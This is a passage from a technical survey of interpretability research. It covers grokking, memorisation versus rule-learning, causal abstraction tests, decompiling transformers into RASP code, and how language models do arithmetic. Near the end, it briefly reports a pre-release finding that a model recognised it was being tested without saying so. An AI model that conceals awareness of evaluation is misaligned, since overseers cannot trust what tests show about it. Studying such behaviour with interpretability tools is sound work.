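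Song and Ye explain this as a race. For each network size, they measured how long the network took to learn division and how long a network of the same size took to memorise random answers with the same information content. Both times fell as networks grew, roughly according to

$$T_{\text{gen}}\propto P^{-1.11},\qquad T_{\text{mem}}\propto e^{15.5f}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $f$ is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. If we double the size of a network so that $f$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, it learns division about 2.2 times as fast but memorises about 22 times as fast. Small networks therefore find the rule first, and large ones memorise first and generalise later. Across ten primes, the size at which grokking began closely tracked the size at which the two times were equal, although it was typically about a third smaller.

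Larger primes have more pairs to memorise, which slows memorisation. Song and Ye predicted from their fitted curves that beyond a prime of about 168, no network size would show a delay in every run. This was roughly right, as they found sizes that did at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The wider trend matches what Nanda and colleagues observed when their networks had enough data and learned modular addition without a delay.

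### Known tasks and new tasks

The same two kinds of solution exist for tasks that a model has to work out from its prompt. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences generated by a fixed number of Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities.

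One solution is to store the tables of all the training chains, work out which chain produced the sequence, and use its table. The other is to count which states followed the current one earlier in the prompt. If state 3 has occurred eight times and state 7 came next six of those times, this method gives state 7 a probability of about 75%. Recalling a table works with a shorter prompt, but only for chains from the training data. It differs from recalling stored text because the sequence can be new.

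The transformers trained on few chains learned to recall and failed on sequences from new chains. With many chains, they abruptly learned to count, which works for any chain. In a middle range, they first learned to count and later switched to recall, the reverse of grokking. The counting phase lasted longer as the number of chains approached the top of this range, becoming about four times as long each time the distance to the top halved.

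Gibson and colleagues explain the two ends of this range differently. At the lower end, the outcome depends on which circuit forms faster, much as in the race Song and Ye describe. At the upper end, the network seems to run out of capacity, since it can no longer reliably encode and retrieve the individual chains.

The two solutions also use different circuits. For counting, the first attention layer records at each position which state came before. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves what followed them, a mechanism called an induction head. For recall, the network averages information about neighbouring states over the whole sequence. The resulting vector identifies the chain, and later layers use it to produce the right probabilities.

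Large language models fit neither description as neatly. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models, which were trained on ordinary web text, on patterns of random tokens. In one test, the prompt contained a random sequence, some unrelated tokens, and then the sequence again without its last token, which the model had to supply. The models could do this even though such sequences are very unlikely to have occurred in their training data, but they did worse when the patterns consisted of rare tokens. A copying program would work equally well for every token, so the researchers conclude that the models neither repeat memorised text nor execute a symbolic algorithm. However, a general copying mechanism could also fail on rare tokens, because training adjusts their vectors less often and leaves them less distinct.

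### Do storing and computing use separate weights?

If a model stored memorised text in separate weights, removing those weights would stop it from reciting the text but leave its other abilities intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They ranked parts of the model's feed-forward weights by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction.

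For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them stops the model from reciting it. Averaged over many texts, however, these directions have lower curvature than those that many texts depend on. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for every text, and another has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.01. Low average curvature therefore picks out directions that few texts depend on.

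To find these directions, the researchers wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top$$

The vectors $v_j$ are the main directions of the activations entering the matrix, and the vectors $u_i$ are the main directions of the gradients at its output. Their strengths are $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$, respectively. The product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ estimates the average curvature of a component. In three of the model's 32 layers, the researchers kept the components with the highest products, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or exact recitations before and after the deletion.

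| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised web passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Science questions with the relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
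| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

The edit removed most recitation, damaged arithmetic and recall of facts, and left performance on the logic tasks intact. A competing method uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. It was almost as effective on web passages, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. This suggests that memorised passages the edit never targeted also depend on low-curvature directions. Accuracy on rare factual relations, such as a company and its chief executive, fell by as much as 78%, while accuracy on common ones, such as a country and its largest city, hardly changed.

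The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. For a problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums, or a precise procedure that uses weights few other tasks need, and Merullo and colleagues do not claim to know which. The section after next covers addition in language models. The separation was also imperfect, because the edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text (its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 19.0 to 22.8).

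Other experiments suggest that memorised answers build on general circuits. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition, using data in which 5% of the examples had wrong answers, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all of these examples, although it had never been shown the correct sums for them. It learned the wrong answers only later.

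The model still computed the correct answers after it had memorised the wrong ones. Du and colleagues applied the output matrix to the residual stream before the last layer, to see which answer the model would have given at that point. For the examples with wrong answers, this produced the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. After the last layer, the figures were close to 0% and 100%. In a second task, models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training data. When the researchers removed information about the mentor from the activations, the model also became worse at producing the memorised answer, even though it could have stored that answer without working out who the mentor is.

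The two sets of results are compatible. Du and colleagues mainly compared which components take part in each behaviour, while Merullo and colleagues deleted directions within components, and two behaviours can use different directions within the same layer. Another experiment by Merullo and colleagues fits both findings. They trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images, and it reproduced 81.6% of those labels. After a similar edit, it reproduced only 3.5% of them and gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%. Evidently, the classifier could still recognise most of these images, and the edit removed what had been overriding the correct answer.

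A model can't derive a memorised passage of text from a general rule, but reciting it may still depend on general abilities. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, cites controlled experiments in which verbatim memorisation was tied to general language modelling and could not be attributed to specific weights alone. This makes sense if a model stores only what it can't predict from its general knowledge of the language.

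### Memorisers that seem to learn rules first

Researchers without access to a model's weights sometimes infer what it has learned from the order in which its abilities appear. Jian and Manning (2026) compared GPT-2 small's predictions after different verbs throughout training. The model began to distinguish verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", from verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within each group. They took this as evidence that the model learns abstract classes before individual words.

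Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, got the same order from simulated learners that have no classes at all. One of them keeps a separate count for each verb $v$ of the tokens $t$ that follow it, and estimates

$$\hat P_v(t)=\frac{\text{count}(t\mid v)+k}{n+kV}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations of that verb, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $k$ determines how cautious the learner is. With 1,000 tokens and $k=0.001$, a single observation raises the estimated probability of a token from 0.1% to 50%. Verbs in the same class then look different almost immediately, because each has occurred with different tokens. With $k=1$, the probability rises only to 0.2%. Chance differences between verbs stay small, and the preferences that verbs in a class share become detectable first.

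With $k$ at 0.1 or below, individual differences appeared first in at least about 98% of simulated runs. With $k=1$, class differences appeared first in 70% of runs, and in 85% in a version without random variation. The two tests that Jian and Manning used partly explain why class differences often came first with $k=1$, since class differences only have to be larger than differences within a class, while differences within a class have to pass a fixed threshold.

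GPT-2 may still learn classes first, but the order of the curves doesn't establish that. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in a network that represents words by their patterns of use. A model learning "give" has to learn which words tend to follow it, and many of the same words follow "sell".

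## How to tell whether a network runs a given program

Nanda and colleagues could work out how their network adds because it had one layer and one task. With larger networks, researchers usually guess the program first and then test whether some activations behave like its variables.

Correct answers are not enough to show that a network runs a given program. A program that adds three numbers might first compute $S=a+b$ and then $S+c$, or it might first compute $T=b+c$ and then $a+T$. The totals are always the same, so only the intermediate results can show which program a network runs, if it runs either.

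### Swapping one variable

Causal abstraction, a widely used definition of implementation, matches each variable of the program to a part of the network's activations. The network implements the program if changing any of these parts affects the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the program's output.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. In the terminology of *Parasite Features* (2026), the two inputs are the base and the source. The experimenter runs the network on the base but takes the value of one variable from the source. Let the base be 1 + 2 + 3 and the source 4 + 5 + 9. If the program computes $a+b$ first, $S$ is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Running the program on the base with the source's $S$ gives

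$$(4+5)+3=12$$

The experimenter then patches the activations matched to $S$ from the source run into the network's base run. If those activations represent $S$, the output should be 12, although the base total is 6 and the source total is 18. Other outputs would suggest that the activations represent something else.

| What the inserted activations represent | Network's output |
|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 |
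| $b+c$ | 15 |
| $a$ alone | 9 |
| The total | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |

A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output equals the program's.

A network may also spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds $h_1=S+2c$, another holds $h_2=2S-c$, and the next layer computes the total as $(3h_1+h_2)/5$. The two neurons have values (9, 3) for the base and (27, 9) for the source. Copying only $h_1$ from the source gives (27, 3) and a total of 16.8, which fits none of the hypotheses. But we can recover $S=(h_1+2h_2)/5$ and $c=(2h_1-h_2)/5$, replace only $S$ with its source value, and convert back. The neurons then have values (15, 15), and the total is 12.

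An alignment map $\phi$ does this in general. It is an invertible function that converts the activations $h$ into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The experimenter swaps those coordinates and applies the inverse:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}})\ \text{with the coordinates for }S\text{ taken from }\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

A method called distributed alignment search finds the map by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $\phi$ until the outputs after each swap match the program's.

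This search needs the right answer for every swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that these answers usually come from a program someone wrote before studying the model. The search can therefore test a guessed program but won't find one nobody has thought of. It also uses only the final answer each swap should produce. Their method doesn't need the labelled pairs and performs about as well on a standard benchmark.

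### A match for every network

A search over a flexible enough class of maps will always find a match between the network and the program. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any network that solves a task can be perfectly matched to any program for that task. The conditions are that the possible inputs are countable, different inputs produce different activations in every layer, every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the program's variables.

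The network for three-number sums shows why. Suppose one of its layers only stores $a$, $b$ and $c$ and never computes $a+b$. Each input has its own activation vector, so a complex enough map can identify the input from the vector, compute $a+b$, and write the result into the new coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map only has to produce some vector that makes the network output 12, and such a vector exists by assumption. The network then passes the test even though the map did the addition. A different map would make the same layer pass the test for $b+c$.

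Philosophers had seen similar arguments that almost anything implements almost any computation, and many presumed that causal requirements would block them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) acknowledges that the theorem revives the problem if any translation between network and program is allowed.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and prompts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". Their program's one variable records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Swapping its value between two prompts with different patterns should switch the answer to the other name.

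With an eight-layer invertible network as the map, the 410-million-parameter model matched the program almost perfectly before training began and throughout it, although the model only began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could match them to the program too. When a model couldn't do the task, the map must have supplied most of the solution.

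Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for chance findings. Méloux and colleagues note that probes, causal analyses and several other methods have likewise produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

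### Passing the test by accident

Even with a linear map, researchers can find a match that plays no part in the network's normal computation. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others on such "interpretability illusions".

Suppose neuron $u$ always equals $S$, but later layers ignore it and the network computes the total elsewhere. Neuron $w$ is zero for every ordinary input, but if it were active, later layers would add $2w$ to the total. Swapping the activations along the direction halfway between the two neurons moves each neuron by half the difference in $S$, so in the example above $u$ goes from 3 to 6 and $w$ from 0 to 3. Later layers then add 2 × 3, and the total rises from 6 to 12, as the program predicts.

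The same thing would happen for every pair of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy would be 100%, even on new pairs. But $u$ has no effect on the answer, and $w$ carries no information about the sum. We can expose the accident by copying both neurons completely from the source. Then $u$ becomes 9, $w$ stays at 0, and the total remains 6. Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice, and some have published replies to the criticism.

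### Several programs for one network

Two programs can also fit the same network equally well. This is harmless if one program just describes the same computation in less detail than the other. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to check whether two vectors are equal, whether two others are equal, and whether both checks have the same result. One of their programs has a variable for each of the first two checks, and another has a variable only for the first. Both could correctly describe the same network.

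Other cases are real conflicts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a finding that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. They therefore treat a match between a circuit and an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

Researchers can instead test whether two models use the same procedure without first describing it. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's. If models A and B use the same procedure, a variant of A should be as similar to B as to A. The score is near 1 when this comparison cannot distinguish the models and near 0 when it can.

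They tested the method on transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. The method distinguished the programs when tested on 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Different sorting programs had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting programs.

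On the task with two names, the average similarity score was 0.73 between models in the GPT-2 family, 0.92 between models in the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could study Pythia 160M and apply the explanation to a model 17 times as large. But two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

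### Ruling out spurious matches

One remedy for overly flexible maps is to allow only linear ones. A linear map can only rotate the activations, so it is much less able to compute the variable itself. In the experiment with Pythia, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own progress.

This restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, but there is evidence that they store some in other ways. In the network that compares vectors, non-linear maps matched the variables in every layer, while linear maps failed to match them in the third. Either the network encoded the variables non-linearly there, or the more powerful non-linear maps computed them afresh. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the Pythia experiment but say they cannot justify this formally. Researchers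 who use probes have the same unresolved argument about how powerful a probe should be.

Transfer to new material is a stricter test. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with different names. Its accuracy was low, although similar maps had worked on new prompts with familiar names. A map that had found the variable for word order should not depend on which names appear. The apparent switch described in the section on conditionals also failed a transfer test.

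Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights. In the vector-comparison task, the most complex map scored over 80% on such a network, so a similar score on a trained network would be weak evidence of what it had learned. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, comparing it with explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

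### A programming language for transformers

These tests require a program that a transformer could plausibly run. RASP, which Weiss and others introduced in 2021, is a family of small programming languages for writing such programs. Its main operations correspond to parts of a transformer:

- **Select** compares every position with the current and earlier ones and gives each pair a score, as an attention head does with queries and keys.
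- **Aggregate** mixes the values at the selected positions, as the same head does with its value vectors.
- **An element-wise operation** transforms the variables at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

A RASP program has a fixed list of steps, much as a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a dialect in which select gives the query at position $i$ and the key at position $s$ the score

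$$\alpha(i,s)=q(i)^\top A\,k(s)$$

and aggregate applies the usual softmax to these scores. This is ordinary attention, except that the entries of the query, key and value vectors have a meaning. A token variable, for example, has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 elsewhere. The matrix $A$ determines which queries match which keys.

One of their programs copies a string in which no token occurs twice. Leaving out the handling of special tokens, we can write it in four lines:

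```
s1   = select(key=position, query=position, match: key = query - 1)
prev = aggregate(s1, token)
s2   = select(key=prev, query=token, match: key = query)
next = aggregate(s2, token)
```

The first two lines record at each position which token came before. The last two find the position whose previous token equals the current token, and retrieve the token there. Suppose the model has read the string "c a t" and a separator, and has already written "c":

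| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | c | a | t | separator | c |
| `prev` | none | start | c | a | t | separator |

The token at position 6 is "c". Only position 3 has "c" as its `prev`, so the program retrieves "a". Once the model has written "a", position 4 matches and the program retrieves "t". A special rule for the separator produces the first letter, and a constant bonus for the end marker stops the copying when no other token scores higher.

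This is an induction head, which Gibson and colleagues found in transformers that count transitions between states. If the string were "c a c t", `prev` would be "c" at the positions of both "a" and "t", and the program would give each position half the weight. For strings in which only pairs of tokens are unique, Huang and colleagues extracted one program with a variable for triples of tokens and another that uses only attention.

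A real transformer never puts all of its attention on the matching position. If the match scores 10 and every other position scores 0, the match gets 99.98% of the attention among 6 positions and 99.3% among 150. If the match scores only 3, its share falls from 80% among 6 positions to 12% among 150. A network can therefore contain a correct rule for copying and still fail on long strings.

### From trained weights to code

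Researchers have conjectured that transformers learn to handle inputs longer than those in their training data (length generalisation) when a short RASP program can solve the task. Huang and colleagues translated the weights of such transformers into code to test whether the transformers actually contain short programs.

The method first rewrites the whole network as a RASP program with the same outputs. This requires replacing the normalisation steps with linear ones, which works only for some models. Each route that information can take through the attention heads gets its own variable, so the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. A model with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a model with four layers of four heads becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

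They then search for a much smaller program by removing lines that have little effect on the output. Where possible, they replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "key equals query". They count the program as a success if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs, where a match means giving the same prediction at every scored position.

Both models above learned to find the most frequent letter in a string, and both reduced to equivalent three-line programs. The program gives every position equal attention to compute each letter's share of the string, then uses these shares as scores. For "b a b c b", the shares are 60% for "b" and 20% each for "a" and "c", so the answer is "b".

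The researchers trained small models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, and formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For the formal languages, the models had to predict which symbols could come next.

| Type of task | Length generalisation | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
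| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

In one slightly surprising program, the model sorts a list by attending from the number it has just written to the larger numbers in the list, most strongly to the smallest of them. An element-wise operation then selects the number that received the most attention. For the list "10 15 4 9", for example, the model selects 9 after writing 4.

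Another model learned the language of brackets nested up to four deep. Attention gives it proportions, not counts, but the start marker always occurs exactly once, so its share serves as the unit. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the start marker has a share of 1/4, opening brackets 2/4 and closing brackets 1/4. Opening brackets exceed closing brackets by one unit, which means one bracket is still open. The next bracket can be an opening one, because the depth is below four, or a closing one, because the depth is above zero.

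Programs of this kind can also contain lookup tables. In a task that involves counting up from one number to another, the model gets each next number from a matrix that maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on. The program's rules for starting and stopping apply to any pair of numbers, but the matrix has a separate entry for each step.

Huang and colleagues derive the program from the weights, which leaves them less freedom than searching over arbitrary maps would. But they refit some functions while simplifying, and the final score measures only whether the program's outputs match the model's. A program can also pass while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten.

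The failures are harder to interpret. The method found no short program in five of the formal-language models, although they generalised to longer inputs. They may contain no such program, or the method may have missed it. The method failed on one model, for brackets up to three deep, because the researchers could not make its normalisation steps linear.

The link between decompilation and length generalisation also depends partly on the test. When Huang and colleagues required the program to match the model only on inputs no longer than those in training, they could decompile some of the models that fail on longer inputs. They still could not decompile others, even on inputs those models handled well.

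### Networks trained to become code

Researchers can train a network that is easy to turn into code, instead of extracting a program after training. Friedman and others did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs, networks whose residual stream consists of separate named variables. Each attention head either copies a value from one position or counts matching positions, and each feed-forward layer is a lookup table.

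Gradient descent cannot choose directly between discrete options, so training starts with mixtures, such as a head that reads 60% of one variable and 40% of another. Training then gradually lowers a setting called the temperature, which pushes each mixture towards a single choice. After training, software converts the network into Python code.

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such networks on nine tasks. Earlier studies had reported how many output tokens were correct, but Lee and colleagues also counted how many complete answers were correct. The table gives both percentages for the best models from their initial runs on five of the tasks.

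| Task | Correct tokens | Correct whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting occurrences | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |

The addition problems used numbers of at most two digits, and each answer had at most five scored positions. If errors had been independent, a token accuracy of 75% would have left at least 24% of the answers fully correct, but only 2.73% were. Changing the mix of one-digit and two-digit numbers in the training data, using a larger model and making other adjustments together raised the share of fully correct answers to 76.30%.

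Converting to discrete choices can also destroy a working solution. In one addition run, the network got 90.50% of whole answers right while it still used mixtures. The program extracted at that point got only 14.16% right, though its scoring differed slightly because it covered only the digits of the answer. When training continued towards discrete choices, accuracy ended at 56.12%. Evidently, no single choice could replace the mixtures, at least in that network.

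Explicit code makes errors easier to find and correct. One program for counting occurrences made no mistakes on its test set, but a search for counterexamples found that it returned 6 for seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but could not output 7, because no training example had required that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, which were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs within the chosen limits.

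Readable code may still be hard to understand. The programs for ranking numbers by frequency have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. It correctly counted four 4s, but when choosing the second number, it used this count to subtract 8.6 from the score of 3 and only 1.4 from the score of 4. The score of 3 had been slightly higher, and the subtraction put 4 well ahead. Lee and colleagues could explain this mistake, but they did not recover the complete ranking procedure.

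### How far this reaches in large models

Nobody has yet turned a large language model into a short program, and Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone could, because the training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that such models contain small programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best example, since researchers have found them in real language models. A year earlier, Eberle and others judged that RASP did not yet apply to real-world generative AI.

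Sun and Toneva tried to break next-word prediction down into simpler tasks. They compared GPT-2's activations when it predicts ordinary text with its activations when it identifies parts of speech. The similarity score was 0.48 across all tokens, and clearly higher for closing brackets and the punctuation at the ends of sentences. This suggests that some predictions rely on grammatical processing, but it does not specify a program that produces them.

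Researchers disagree about how much more they can achieve. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. If it is right, researchers could study neurons directly instead of first separating them into features. They would still have to explain how the neurons work together, which proved difficult even for the 96 components of the ranking programs.

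Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations of networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but it now concentrates more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

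Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change, including the need to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading it. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Anthropic used this method when examining Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. The descriptions indicate what a vector represents at one point in the computation, but not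 the steps the network took to produce it.

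## Addition and subtraction: algorithm, heuristics or table

Arithmetic is a good test case for finding programs in a large language model because the answers are easy to check, and a lookup table, an algorithm and a set of heuristics would produce different errors and activations. A model that used a table would fail on sums it had not stored, and its activations would contain no useful partial results. A model that used the school algorithm would also get new sums right. It would compute digit sums and carries along the way, and if it missed a carry from the ones column, its answer would be 10 too low. A model that used heuristics would get most new sums right within the range they cover. Its activations would contain partial facts about the answer, such as its approximate size, and its wrong answers would often match the right answer on some of these facts. The evidence below mostly concerns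 answers given in one forward pass, without written working.

### Many small pattern detectors

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B, without giving them extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt joined two numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four basic operators, and the answer had to be a single token. The figures here are for Llama 3 8B unless stated otherwise, but the other models gave similar results.

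To find the important components, they patched one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time. For example, they inserted an output from "21+17=" into a run on "226−68=" and measured how much the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. This produced the circuit from the first section, which has an average faithfulness of 0.96. Six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20 and its circuit reaches a faithfulness of only 0.90. Faithfulness compares the right answer's score with the highest score of any token, so a narrow miss counts almost as much as a correct answer, and 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of answers right.

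The first feed-forward layer adds information about each number separately. For example, one neuron is active for numbers above 100 and another for numbers that end in 8. Attention heads copy this information to the "=" sign, where the feed-forward layers from layer 16 onward raise the score of the answer. The model needs only about 200 of the neurons in each of these layers (1.5%).

The researchers compared these neurons with a list of simple patterns. A range neuron responds when one of the numbers or the result lies in a certain interval, and a remainder neuron responds when one of these values leaves a certain remainder when divided by a number such as 3. Other neurons respond to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal numbers. The researchers counted a neuron as matching a pattern if the prompts that most strongly activated it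 overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts that fit the pattern. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons matched at least one pattern.

A simplified version of 226−68 shows how such neurons could together produce an answer that no single neuron represents. One is the neuron from the first section for results between 150 and 180. Suppose another raises the score of every number ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns. Dividing 226 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 and dividing 68 by 3 leaves 2, so the answer must leave 2, and only 158 does.

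However, these three would not be enough, because neurons add to candidates' scores rather than eliminate candidates. Another 44 numbers from 0 to 999 meet two of the three conditions. If each condition added 3 to a number's logit, 158 would have the highest score but a probability of only about 24%. A confident answer requires many more such contributions.

Switching off neurons confirmed that the patterns matter. When the researchers disabled all neurons of one type, accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. They could also predict from the numbers in a prompt which neurons the answer would depend on. In Pythia 6.9B, disabling 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. These experiments are better evidence than the figure of 91%, because the list of patterns is long (remainders alone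 give 83 for each number) and the researchers chose the types of pattern by looking at the neurons.

On average, more neurons matched the prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong than the prompts it got right, so its errors did not come from a lack of matching neurons. Together, though, those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score on the prompts it got wrong. In Pythia, the detectors accumulated gradually from training step 23,000, the earliest saved copy that was good at arithmetic, and the researchers found no sign that the detectors had replaced an older method. This differs from grokking in small networks, where a rule displaces stored answers. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of sums.

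### Numbers on a helix

A rival account starts from how models represent numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260. They kept a tenth of the sums for testing, and the model got 99.74% of those right. A table of the training sums could not do this, because even if it used 93+15 to answer 15+93, it could answer at most about 80% of the test sums.

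They then found that each layer changes the scores of possible answers in waves that rise and fall across the numbers. For 15+93, some layers raise the scores of all even numbers, and others raise the scores of numbers near 108. Each wave is a cosine that peaks at the right answer, as in the network trained on addition modulo 113. A wave with a period of 10 peaks at 98, 108, 118 and so on. A wave with a period of 520 has only one peak among the possible answers, but it is so broad that 109 scores almost as high as 108. The model therefore needs slow waves to find the approximate size of the answer and fast waves to find its exact value.

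Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out waves with periods above or below about 10. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each filter. Without a filter, it was 99.7%.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Fast | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

Without slow waves in the feed-forward layers, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. The waves seem to come from training on ordinary text. GPT-2 small reached only 54% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch, but 100% with fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model.

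Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar waves in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. They model the activation vector for a number $a$ as

$$h_a=C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right)^{\!\top}$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and fit the matrix $C$ to the model's activations. Each number then has a position on a line and on four circles. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

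On this account, the model adds by rotation, as small networks do when they learn modular addition. On the circle with period 10, adding 1 is a turn of 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after removing a full turn, and numbers ending in 5 are at 180°. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95.

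If the model scored candidates by adding up the four cosines with equal weights, the result would depend on how far a candidate is from the right answer:

| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
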